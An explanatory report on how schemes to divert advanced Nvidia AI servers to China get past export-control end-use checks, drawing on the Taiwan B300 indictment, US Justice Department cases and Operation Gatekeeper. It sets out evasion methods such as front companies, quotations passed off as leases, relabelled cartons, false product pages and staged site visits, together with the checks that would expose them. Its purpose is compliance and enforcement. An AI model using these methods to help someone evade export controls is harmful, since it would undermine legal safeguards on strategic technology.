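# How chip diversion schemes defeat end-use checks: relabelling, dummy hardware and staged inspections

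## What an end-use check is meant to establish

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run large AI models. Under its export controls, sellers must get a government licence before shipping certain goods to certain buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs and enforces the system.

A buyer who cannot get a licence may try to get the chips through somebody who can, or who does not need one. Officials call it diversion when controlled goods go to a buyer, country or use other than the one declared. Usually, a pass-through company orders the goods as the declared end user, meaning the organisation that will possess and run the hardware, and sends them on to the real buyer.

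An end-use check is any check, by a government or an exporter, that the declared end user and the declared use are real. It can be an hour's search of a company register or a visit to a data centre by an official with a list of serial numbers. Even a visit can mislead. US prosecutors have alleged that one group of defendants showed inspectors dummy servers, which were non-working replicas, in place of machines that had gone to China. A check's value depends on which statement about the hardware it is supposed to support, and that depends on the stage of the sale at which it happens and whether the sale needed a licence.

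### Which sales need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The main control applies to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some data-centre chips are controlled at lower scores if their performance is high for their area. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set these thresholds when it revised the original controls of October 2022.

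The control also covers computers that contain such chips. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives the product codes a checker will see on the paperwork: 3A090 for chips, 4A090 for computers, and related codes ending in ".z". Most controlled chips travel inside an AI server, a computer that usually holds eight of them, so a checker normally has to find the server.

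For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is well over it.

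The conditions require the seller to certify that exports will not delay any order from a US customer, and that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau do not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test the chips there before export, though it may test a sample that it picks from each batch. The buyer must screen the customers who will use the chips remotely, and the seller must give BIS a list of remote users who are, or whose parent companies are, in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places.

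Few chips may now move this way. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in its latest quarter before it stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that it would ship no more and had left the revenue out of its forecast (Caixin, *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期*, 2026). Nvidia made this decision itself and the licence policy still stands, so another seller with an eligible chip can apply.

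Whether a buyer needs a licence depends on who owns it as well as where it is. Since November 2023, the requirement has covered companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore needs a licence just as its parent does. It became unclear whether this still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that had moved the requirement to another part of the regulations. BIS confirmed that it does in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. One odd result is that a Chinese company has a better legal chance of getting H200s for a site in Shenzhen, where BIS reviews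 applications case by case, than for a site in Frankfurt, where it presumes refusal.

The largest recent change came on 19 November 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS now requires a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it says present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule restores the older licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. D:1 and D:4 list countries that raise national-security and missile-technology concerns, respectively. Vietnam and the Gulf states have long been on one or the other.

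In December 2026 the position is therefore as follows.

| Sale | Position |
|---|---|
| End user in China or Macau; H200-class chips or slower, exported from the United States | Licence needed; case-by-case review if the seller meets the conditions |
| End user in China or Macau; faster chips, or chips re-exported from a third country | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal |
| Company outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal |
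| Other destinations in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 | Licence needed |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence needed, unless the receiving company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files reports |
| Data centre anywhere that the seller knows will supply large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau | Licence needed; case-by-case review |
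| Anywhere else | No licence needed |

The last row is defined by exclusion. Under the Country Groups to date, it includes Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and most of the European Union. It could shrink quickly, because the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the State Department or the White House.

### One server, from factory to data centre

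A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips passes through several companies before it is used. Nvidia designs the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Nvidia sells them to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which adds processors, memory, networking, power supplies and a case, and puts its own serial number on the finished machine. The server maker sells the server to a distributor, or sometimes straight to the customer. The distributor sells it to the company that has declared itself the end user. That company installs it in a data centre, which often belongs to another company.

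Nvidia can thus be two or three contracts away from the people who run the server, and may know only what the companies in between report about them. Much of the route also lies outside the United States, but US law still applies to the goods because BIS claims authority over certain products made abroad with American technology. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule keeps that claim worldwide for advanced computing.

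Before accepting an order, the server maker or distributor screens the customer. It checks the buyer's name against government lists of restricted companies and asks who owns the buyer, where the servers will go and what they will be used for. Most of this is desk work on documents the buyer supplies.

If the sale needs a licence, the seller applies to BIS. For some applications, BIS makes a pre-licence check, in which an official looks into the buyer, and perhaps visits it, before the agency decides. There is no hardware to inspect yet, but the official can establish that the company exists, that it has a plausible site with enough power and cooling, and that its staff can explain the order.

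Customs control happens when the server crosses a border. Customs officers have the declared description, value, sender and recipient, and can open a crate if something looks wrong, but they open very few. The control therefore depends mainly on the papers being true. Misdeclaration (a false description of the goods on customs or shipping papers) directly undermines it, as does relabelling, which means covering or replacing the marks that identify a product, its maker or its serial number.

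Two kinds of check take place after delivery. In an exporter audit, the seller's compliance staff or a hired auditor checks the buyer or its stock. In a post-shipment verification, a government official visits to confirm that the goods are at the location given in the paperwork. These are the most informative checks in the chain because they deal with physical hardware at an actual site. They also come last, so an inspector who finds a server missing can report the loss but is unlikely to recover the server.

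### When no licence is needed

If a sale needs no licence, BIS receives no application and does no pre-licence check. No official asks about the buyer before the server leaves, so screening is left mostly to the seller.

Until 19 November 2026, this was the usual case in much of Southeast Asia. A server sold in 2025 to a Malaysian company without a Chinese parent generally needed no licence, so usually only the people making the sale had checked the buyer, and no official had. The gap has now partly closed for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It remains open for buyers in those countries with American headquarters or an American parent, where the seller reports the sale instead of applying for a licence. It also remains open for all the countries in the last row of the table.

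A sale that would otherwise need no licence requires one if the seller knows that the chips are going on to China, and US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says in the November rule that exporters and data centres must examine their customers for direct or indirect ownership or control from D:5 countries or Macau. But the seller may lose the sale by asking hard questions, and it cannot make a customer or a foreign bank answer them, so it seems poorly placed to carry most of the burden of checking.

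Ownership is the hardest thing for an end-use check to establish. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that would have extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, to stop listed companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. BIS then suspended the rule for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. For AI chips, the separate headquarters test partly closes this gap because it applies to any subsidiary with a Chinese ultimate parent, even an unlisted one, but it works only if the seller identifies the parent.

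BIS can still conduct a post-shipment verification for a sale without a licence, but it first has to learn that the sale took place. An exporter in the United States files an electronic declaration for a shipment of this value, and BIS can search those filings. A server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Japan generates no such filing.

### Five separate claims

"Verifying the end use" involves at least five separate findings, though people often talk of it as one. An inspector should know which of them a given piece of evidence supports.

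1. The buyer is real. A company of that name exists, does the kind of business it describes, and has a reason to want the servers.
2. The goods arrived at the declared address.
3. They are the goods that the seller sold, with the same chips inside and not merely the same labels outside.
4. They are still there, weeks or years after delivery.
5. The declared user is the one using them.

Suppose a cloud company in Japan orders 100 servers with eight H200s each. Its accounts are in order, its data centre exists, and a visiting official finds a working business, but none of that shows where the servers went. The freight company produces a signed receipt for 100 crates at the right address, which is good evidence of delivery but weak evidence of what the crates contained. An auditor opens the machines, tests them and matches the chips to Nvidia's records, which establishes the contents as of that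 afternoon. Six months later the auditor returns and finds all 100 still running, but a customer in Shanghai may be renting them full-time over the internet.

Evidence for a later item on the list sometimes establishes an earlier one too. For example, showing that the right chips are in the building today also shows that they arrived. Evidence for an earlier item hardly ever establishes a later one, and the cheapest checks cover the earliest items. The laboratory test in the China licence policy gives strong evidence of what the chips are, from a tester with no stake in the sale, but it takes place in the United States before export. It cannot show whether those chips, or any chips, reach the buyer's site.

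The fourth claim, that the chips are still there, needs repeated checks, unlike the earlier ones. One good piece of evidence can permanently settle whether a delivery happened, but evidence that the chips are still in place holds only up to the last check. The interval between visits therefore matters as much as the quality of each visit.

The fifth claim has only recently gained much legal force. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that reading, a data centre in Malaysia could lawfully rent H200s to a company even if it was illegal to ship them to that company. BIS now makes assertions about the legal status of such past arrangements that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable", so their legality is not entirely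 settled.

The limit is now numerical. A sale needs a licence if the seller knows that a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. At 15,800 TPP per chip, that is about 760 H200s, or 95 servers, so the Japanese company in the example would exceed the limit if it rented all its machines to Shanghai. An operator that passes the limit by taking on such customers after delivery also needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Operators that were already serving them have 90 days from 19 November to get one. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those run by online shops and social media companies.

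The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as treating remote access more like physical shipment. This is awkward for inspectors, because counting machines does not reveal who has logged in to them. To find that out, inspectors need customer contracts, billing records and usage logs, all of which the operator holds.

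### How many checks, and by whose leave

BIS reports pre-licence checks and post-shipment verifications as a single total. It completed more than 1,000 a year in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, for controlled goods of every kind, of which AI servers are a small part. Around 2024 it had roughly ten export control officers abroad, in posts that included Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt and Helsinki. Each officer covers a region. The one in Singapore had most of Southeast Asia, and the one in Dubai had much of the Middle East. Agents travelling from the United States and commercial staff at embassies also make some of the visits. These figures are approximate and predate the November 2026 rule. Current ones are in BIS's annual report to Congress.

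Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in one quarter would amount to 8,000 to 10,000 servers, assuming an eight-chip server costs $250,000 to $300,000. One visit can cover a whole data centre, so the number of servers is not directly comparable with the number of visits. But a few officers who have to cover all of industry will see only a small fraction of the machines, and most of those only once.

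American officers need the host government's consent to carry out a check abroad, because international law does not allow one state's officials to exercise their powers on another's territory without permission. An American officer in Singapore has no right to enter a warehouse, open a crate or make anybody answer a question, so the visit also depends on the company's cooperation. In China, BIS has to arrange its visits through the Ministry of Commerce, which can delay or decline them. The host government therefore has a say in when an inspection takes place, and the company usually learns of it in advance.

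The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can penalise refusal or deceit because it controls whether the company can keep buying American goods. It has added companies to the Entity List, its main list of restricted buyers, for their conduct during checks. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities* describes one such round, covering 46 entities in six countries, in which the reasons included evasive or misleading behaviour during end-use checks. BIS now also threatens countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

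An exporter's auditor, by contrast, gets access through the sales contract. Before agreeing to ship, the seller can write in a right to visit, open machines and see records. The seller has the most leverage at that point because the buyer does not yet have the servers.

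## Checking the buyer and the site before release

Before releasing the servers, a careful seller finds out who owns the buyer, what business it has done and where its money comes from. The seller then asks for a signed end-use statement and proof that the buyer has a site, and sends someone to inspect it. The later checks generally take more work, and the visit can take several people a day or more.

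Checks before release have had mixed results. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that in 2025 a trading company won approval to buy 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for a data centre that could not have run them. They say employees of Nvidia, the server maker, the distributor and the data centre helped. American prosecutors allege that another group falsely certified an order for 750 servers. That sale fell through after the chip maker could not confirm the end user.

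### Who the buyer is

The seller checks ownership first because a parent company in China or Macau changes the legal position of the whole sale. It asks the buyer to name its shareholders and ultimate parent, then compares the answers with company registers and government lists. A register is better evidence than the buyer's own chart, but it may show only the immediate owner, whose own owners are listed in another country's register. If the seller can't trace ownership all the way up, it should record the ultimate parent as unknown.

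BIS regulations have long included a general list of "red flags", which are facts suggesting that a sale may not be what it seems. The list includes a product that does not fit the buyer's line of business, a buyer with little or no business background, an offer to pay cash for something buyers normally finance, a refusal of routine installation or training, and a freight company named as the final destination.

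BIS added red flags for AI chips in its guidance of 13 May 2025. It told sellers to be wary of a customer that had received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the China controls began, and of a data centre that cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the hardware. It also advised them to check when the customer was incorporated and where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

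Many honest AI companies were founded after October 2022, so a recent date of incorporation proves little by itself. A seller who sees a red flag can still make the sale, but must first ask about it, get an explanation that makes sense and keep a record of it. A seller who ships without doing so, or who deliberately avoids learning the answer, risks being treated as having known about the diversion.

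Sometimes a company's name doesn't match its business. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors allege that two of the four defendants owned it and that the group used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 allegedly carried 400 A100 chips, enough for 50 eight-chip servers. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 H200 chips. These were allegations in an indictment when the department announced them in November 2025.

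An estate agent's order for A100s would have given a seller reason to stop. But the alleged supplier was an Alabama electronics company run by another defendant, so on the prosecutors' account the person best placed to question the order was part of the scheme. A seller further up the chain would have seen an American electronics company buying electronics. Checking only the direct customer can therefore miss a suspicious buyer one sale later, even if that buyer makes no effort to look plausible.

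### Where the money comes from

A pass-through company can rarely pay for a large order itself, so the real buyer usually has to put up the money. That makes payment one of the more useful things for a seller to check. The seller can compare the order with the company's accounts and ask which bank account the payment will come from and who funded it. In the Florida case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

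When a server maker sells through a distributor, it sees only the distributor's payment, which comes from a company it has dealt with for years. To learn anything about the end user's funds, it has to ask the distributor for evidence of the end user's own payment, including the date and the account it came from. A distributor that pays for a very large order before an unfamiliar customer has paid is taking a considerable risk, and the server maker should find out why.

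### What a signature adds

In an end-user statement, the buyer names the organisation that will run the servers and the address where it will install them, and promises not to pass them to restricted buyers. Anyone prepared to divert the servers will presumably sign a false statement too, so the signature is poor evidence that the statement is true. The statement is still useful because it commits the buyer to details that somebody can check, and gives prosecutors written evidence of a lie if the buyer invented them.

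The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a case in which the seller checked the details of an order. According to the criminal complaints, in October 2023 one of three defendants ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company, in the name of a company in Thailand. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The defendant signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 transferred more than $20 million as partial payment.

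A compliance review was due that month, and the defendant asked the seller to add two associates to the emails about it. The seller replied that one associate's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the emails. In early February the chipmaker tried to verify the end user in Thailand but could not. The purchase never went through. In April the defendant tried to order another 500 servers for a second Thai company and signed another end-user certificate, but that purchase also failed.

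The complaints also quote the defendants' messages. In June 2023, when one of them passed on a request for more details about the company, its customers and its revenue, another replied, "I fake these weeks ago." A draft message from March 2024 invited others to act as a "pass through partner for customers in China". When the department announced the charges in March 2026, it described them as unproven allegations.

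The department does not say that the failed verification ended the first deal. But the buyers had already paid $20 million and had good reason to continue, and the doubts raised in January and February are the only obstacles in its account. The useful questions also took little effort, since a checker could notice that the supposed customer was missing from its own correspondence without opening a server or flying to Bangkok.

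### Which warning signs paper can remove

A seller should give little weight to an explanation backed only by documents from the buyer, because someone else usually has better evidence on each warning sign.

| Warning sign | Can the buyer's papers alone remove it? | Who holds better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Possible parent in China or Macau | Often, if the seller accepts an ownership declaration | Company registers in each country up the chain |
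| No business history | Partly: a website, brochure or customer list can fill the gap, but the incorporation date stays the same | Company register, tax filings, past customers |
| Product does not fit the business | Often, with a new business plan | Past customers, and technical staff who can explain the order |
| Buyer cannot afford the order | Often, if a distributor pays | The distributor's bank records |
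| Nobody has named an end user | Yes, with a signed statement | The named end user, reached through contact details found independently |
| No site | Often, if the seller accepts any document with a data centre's name on it | The data-centre operator's contracts department |
| Site too small | Only if the seller accepts the buyer's figures | The operator's engineers and the signed power contract |

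Documents help a buyer least when the site is checked, because they cannot change how much electricity a room has. The check works only if somebody compares the room's power supply with what the order needs. In Taiwan, apparently either nobody did this or the comparison did not affect the decision.

### The Taiwan B300 case

The Keelung District Prosecutors' Office announced its indictment on 24 August 2026. The account below comes from the prosecutors, who have yet to prove it in court.

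Press reports give the number of defendants as either eight or nine. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) explains the difference. Eight people face charges of breach of trust and forgery over the exports: a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at the Taiwan branch of the server maker Supermicro, the chief executive of the distributor Albatron Technology, a project manager at the data-centre operator Chief Telecom, the president of the server trader Flying Tiger Technology, and the heads of a customs broker and a trading company. The ninth runs an electronics company and faces charges only in a related case, over about NT$39 million allegedly taken from Albatron. Neither total includes the man who prosecutors believe really controlled Flying Tiger. He was still wanted at the time of the indictment.

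Supermicro and Nvidia required buyers of these servers to be on an approved list, document the end user and end use, and agree not to resell. *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查* (葉, 2026), the fullest account of how the checks failed, describes the list as Supermicro's, while Focus Taiwan calls it Nvidia's. Flying Tiger got onto the list, but the prosecutors have not disclosed how. They allege that in February 2025 the people behind Flying Tiger also took control of a company in Japan, to use later as a transit point.

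This kind of approval is given to a company, and the order may come months later. Flying Tiger found a Chinese buyer and began arranging the purchase in July 2025. SETN's *盜賣晶片藏鏡人／輝達美超微台灣高層涉盜賣 中國3藏鏡人身分曝光* names two Chinese companies, Leading and Shanghai Yuanxi, as the suspected customers behind the orders.

According to 葉, one of the Supermicro managers told Flying Tiger how Supermicro reviewed such sales, so that Flying Tiger could prepare the right documents in advance. He also helped it approach the Nvidia manager for an allocation of servers. Albatron's chief executive arranged for Flying Tiger to buy through Albatron, which advanced the money. Supermicro therefore never examined where Flying Tiger's funds came from. Domino Theory's *Taiwan chip smuggling indictments raise questions about corporate compliance and legal loopholes*, citing the trade newspaper Digitimes, also attributes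 this to the use of a listed distributor. 王 (2026), in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*, adds that the Nvidia manager allegedly concealed that Flying Tiger lacked funds and that a Chinese company was paying.

Large orders also triggered a site visit, and the threshold was almost certainly eight or more servers. 王's Chinese report for Taiwan's Central News Agency has "8台以上", which in Taiwanese legal usage includes eight, and Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* also gives eight or more. Focus Taiwan, the agency's English service, has "more than eight", which looks like a translation error. An order for 130 servers was far above the threshold on either reading.

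On 8 September 2025, Flying Tiger's president filled in Supermicro's end-user statement. He named Flying Tiger as the end user and Taiwan as the place of installation, promised not to export the servers to anyone under US sanctions, and gave details of space supposedly rented from Chief Telecom. Two days later, he visited the data centre with the Nvidia manager, the Supermicro manager, Albatron's chief executive and the head of the trading company. All five are now defendants. Other Supermicro and Nvidia employees also came but, according to 葉, knew nothing of the plan.

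Flying Tiger presented a quotation from Chief Telecom as if it were a lease. A quotation is only an offer to rent space at a certain price. It does not show that the customer accepted or paid, or that the operator set aside a single rack. A signed contract would have given the number of racks, the power reserved, the starting date and the term, and Chief Telecom's contracts department could have confirmed it. (Even a lease can be false, as prosecutors allege in the American case against Supermicro employees.)

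葉 reports that the space Flying Tiger had actually rented was plainly too small for 130 racked servers and their power and network bandwidth. Prosecutors allege that the defendants knew this and hid it. The Nvidia manager then emailed senior colleagues that the verification was complete and asked them to approve the order. Supermicro agreed to sell all 130 servers.

The visit took people from both companies to a real data centre with a real operator, but still produced a false result. The people who knew what to look for allegedly had reasons to keep quiet, and those who made the decision had only an email to rely on. If the approval form had required the contracted power in kilowatts, with the operator's document attached, someone at Nvidia's headquarters could have spotted the problem from there.

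### How the servers left Taiwan

The three transactions covered 2, 64 and 64 servers. After Flying Tiger received the first two servers, its original buyer could not pay, and Albatron's chief executive allegedly introduced another Chinese customer. During the second transaction, the other Supermicro manager hinted to his colleague that he knew where the servers were going. Prosecutors allege that the colleague gave him a share of the proceeds to keep quiet. Flying Tiger's two leading figures then allegedly gave Supermicro another false statement to obtain delivery of a batch of 64.

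All 66 servers from the first two transactions reached Chinese buyers, in three batches. Fifty of them went through Indonesia. The other 16 probably went straight to China, since the Taipei Times (2026) lists direct shipment among the routes. Eight servers from the third transaction went to Japan, then to Hong Kong, then to Chinese buyers. PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* reports that the company some of the defendants had set up in Japan helped move them. The man in charge of Flying Tiger allegedly made more than $21.2 million on these 74 servers, or about $287,000 each.

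The last 56 were also meant for a company in Japan. Taiwanese customs officers stopped them after detecting irregularities, which the Taipei Times does not specify. PBS adds that some of the defendants allegedly created fake websites and falsified information to evade export restrictions. They allegedly used false product pages to support an application for an export permit. An official deciding such an application should confirm exactly what the product is by looking up the model on the maker's own site or asking the maker, instead of following a link that the applicant supplies.

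The checks before release do not seem to have exposed the scheme. SETN reports that investigators came across it while working on a drug-smuggling case. This makes it hard to judge how common such schemes are, because a similar group with no connection to drugs might not have attracted attention.

The charges reflect Taiwanese law more than the seriousness of the exports. According to a March report in the Taipei Times (2026), Taiwan restricted exports of high-end chips only to Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and sending them to China without permission would normally bring a fine. Prosecutors have instead charged the defendants with betraying their employers' trust and forging documents. The end-user statement did not keep the servers in Taiwan, but false paperwork of this kind is now central to the criminal case.

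Prosecutors have asked for the maximum sentence of five years for four defendants, including the Nvidia manager, whom they accuse of playing down his part and shifting blame. 王 reports that Albatron's chief executive and the head of the electronics company confessed in the related case about Albatron's money, and that prosecutors have asked the court to be lenient with them. SETN's *違法轉運高階伺服器至中國！青雲高層遭聲押 櫃買祭百萬重罰* reports that the Taipei Exchange, where Albatron's shares trade, fined the company NT$1 million for serious weaknesses in its sales and purchasing controls.

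### Comparing the order with the site's power

Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, points out that the alleged scheme was a matter of documents, with no hacking and no counterfeit hardware. A simple physical calculation is a good answer to a scheme of that kind. The power an order needs is

**power needed = number of servers × rated power of each server**

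and the checker compares the result with the power that the buyer has under contract at the site.

The rated power should come from the maker's specification for the exact model on the order. Nvidia rates the DGX B300, its own server with eight B300 chips, at about 14 kW. Supermicro's machines use the same eight-chip board, but their power consumption varies somewhat with the processors, fans and cooling. 130 servers need 1.82 MW at 14 kW each, or 1.95 MW at 15 kW, which is a reasonable allowance for a configuration that draws more power.

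Neither figure includes the electricity a data centre uses for cooling or loses in its power equipment. If these add 40%, the building needs about 2.5 MW from the grid to run 1.82 MW of servers. Operators usually sell space by the power available to the customer's equipment, so the checker should compare a rental contract with the 1.82 MW and the building's grid connection with the 2.5 MW. Mixing the two up can make a site look much larger or smaller than it is.

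Counting racks is a poor substitute for checking the power supply. About four B300 servers fit in a standard rack by height, so a visitor who saw 33 empty racks might easily think there was room for all 130 servers. But each server needs 14 kW, and many ordinary data-centre racks supply only 5 to 10 kW. A room with 33 racks at 8 kW each has 264 kW in all, which is enough for 18 of the servers, and only if the operator can route more than one rack's worth of power to a single server.

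Inadequate cooling can also rule out a site. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so a room that can remove only 300 kW of heat cannot run 1.82 MW of servers for long, however much power is available. Some server models need liquid cooling and cannot run at a site without the pipework for it.

Bandwidth is weaker evidence than power. A site without enough power cannot run all its servers, but the bandwidth they need depends on the work. Prosecutors mention bandwidth in the Taiwan case, and a company that planned to rent out 130 servers over the internet would need a good connection. A company training a model on data it already holds on site may need little. Low bandwidth is therefore a reason to ask what the servers are for.

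Dividing the contracted power by the power of one server gives the largest number of servers the site can support. A contract for 200 kW covers 14 B300 servers, so a buyer who orders 130 has to explain the other 116. If the buyer already has equipment at the site, the checker should subtract that equipment's power use from the contracted power before dividing.

A lack of power at the site can have an honest explanation. Buyers often order servers before a building is finished because chips and grid connections both have long waiting times. The seller can then release the servers in stages as power becomes available. The Taiwan order was already shipped in stages. The first two servers needed only 28 kW, which a modest site could supply, but the first 66 needed about 924 kW. If Supermicro had refused to release the last 64 until an independent engineer had seen those 66 running at Chief Telecom,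 the buyer would have had to show machines that were already in China running in a room that could not have powered them.

The larger a false order is, the fewer sites can plausibly house it, and this applies to the Thailand case as well. The Justice Department does not name the chips, but if the 600 controlled servers were eight-chip H100 machines, at about 10 kW each, they would have needed around 6 MW. Few sites in Thailand could have supplied that much power to a new customer in early 2024, and a seller could have called the operators of any that might have.

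### One site, several orders

A site that passes the capacity test may still be cover for diversion, because the servers may never arrive or may be moved elsewhere later.

The calculation can also mislead when several sellers rely on the same site. Suppose a buyer has 2 MW under contract and orders 130 B300 servers from each of three server makers. Each maker correctly calculates that its order needs 1.82 MW, finds that the site has 2 MW, and approves the sale. Together the 390 servers need 5.46 MW, so at least 248 of them can't run at the site.

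No single server maker can see this from its own records. Nvidia is better placed because it supplies the chips to all of them, and in the Taiwan case its approval was part of the process. If Nvidia recorded the declared address and power requirement for every large order, it could compare the total power required at each site with the site's capacity. This would not catch a buyer who combined Nvidia servers with another company's, and Nvidia would depend on server makers and distributors to report addresses accurately. BIS could in principle do the same across all suppliers, but only for sales that need a licence.

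The data-centre operator knows the most, because it has a contract with each customer and a limited supply of power to sell. A seller can ask it to confirm in writing how much power the customer has reserved, from what date, and how much of that power other equipment already uses. But the person who answers may be involved in the scheme. At Chief Telecom, the obvious person to ask would have been the project manager handling Flying Tiger's account, who is now one of the defendants. The seller should therefore send the request to the operator's contracts or engineering department, using contact details it has found itself, and have the reply sent straight to the people who decide whether to release the servers.

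## Checking shipments for false labels and false descriptions

After a seller releases the servers, people who took no part in the sale make the next checks. A freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others, books the flight and prepares the papers. Customs officers decide whether the goods may leave, enter or pass through a country.

The fullest record of how such checks fail comes from Operation Gatekeeper, an American investigation into Nvidia chips sent to China. One man has admitted smuggling. Prosecutors allege that others had workers cover Nvidia's marks with the name of a company that does not seem to exist, and that the export papers listed the goods as adapters. As far as the court papers show, people who talked to investigators exposed more of the scheme than checks on the paperwork did.

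### What customs and the forwarder see

A customs officer checking an export from the United States has an electronic filing with a short description of the goods, a tariff code, a value, a weight and the names of the sender and recipient. The exporter or its forwarder must file for any goods worth $2,500 or more, and for goods of any value that need a licence. For air freight, the filing is due two hours before departure, which leaves officers little time to ask questions.

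The filing also has a field for the export control code, such as 4A090 for a computer with controlled chips. The tariff code is separate and comes from an international system for setting duties and compiling statistics. In that system, computers fall under heading 8471, computer parts under 8473 and electrical switches under 8536. These headings are so broad that a graphics card for video games can share one with a board of eight H200s, so the officer cannot tell from even a correct tariff code whether the goods need a licence.

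The forwarder sees more, including the invoice, the packing list and the shipper's instructions, and it knows who sends the emails and who pays. Its staff or the warehouse's staff handle the cartons and can read the labels, but they normally have no reason to open anything.

Almost all of this information comes from the shipper. The main exceptions are the freight's weight and size, which the carrier usually measures itself because it bases its charges on them.

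### Why false labels and false papers go together

An Nvidia carton can expose an export filing that describes H200s as adapters, and an invoice that lists H200s can expose a carton with a false brand on it. But if the paperwork and the label are false in the same way, they match, and an officer who compares them has no obvious reason to look further.

Comparing a shipment's papers with its cartons is normally a reasonable check, because the manufacturer prints the carton and the exporter fills in the form. After relabelling, the same group has written both, so a match is weak evidence that either is accurate. A useful check needs information that did not come from the shipper, such as the manufacturer's records or an inspection of the hardware by someone who can identify it.

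### Operation Gatekeeper: the purchases

The court papers concern three men. Alan Hao Hsu, who owned a Texas company called Hao Global, pleaded guilty with his company on 10 October 2025, so the facts in his plea are admitted. Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, have pleaded not guilty. One BIS agent, Fox (2025), swore the affidavit against Yuan in *Criminal Complaint*, and another, O'Neill (2025), swore the one against Gong in a separate *Criminal Complaint*. Much of the text is the same in both. These affidavits only have to show probable cause, and no jury has yet heard the evidence.

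The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors think only about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, a local report based on the court papers. The report also says that Hsu paid $53 million towards orders of $160.8 million.

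Hao Global was a pass-through company, which the affidavits call a straw purchaser. It had been inactive for about ten years when Hsu, operating from a vacant office suite, began buying chips through it in October 2024. The Wire China identifies the seller as Lenovo. The first order was $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each carry eight AI chips and fit inside a server. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen.

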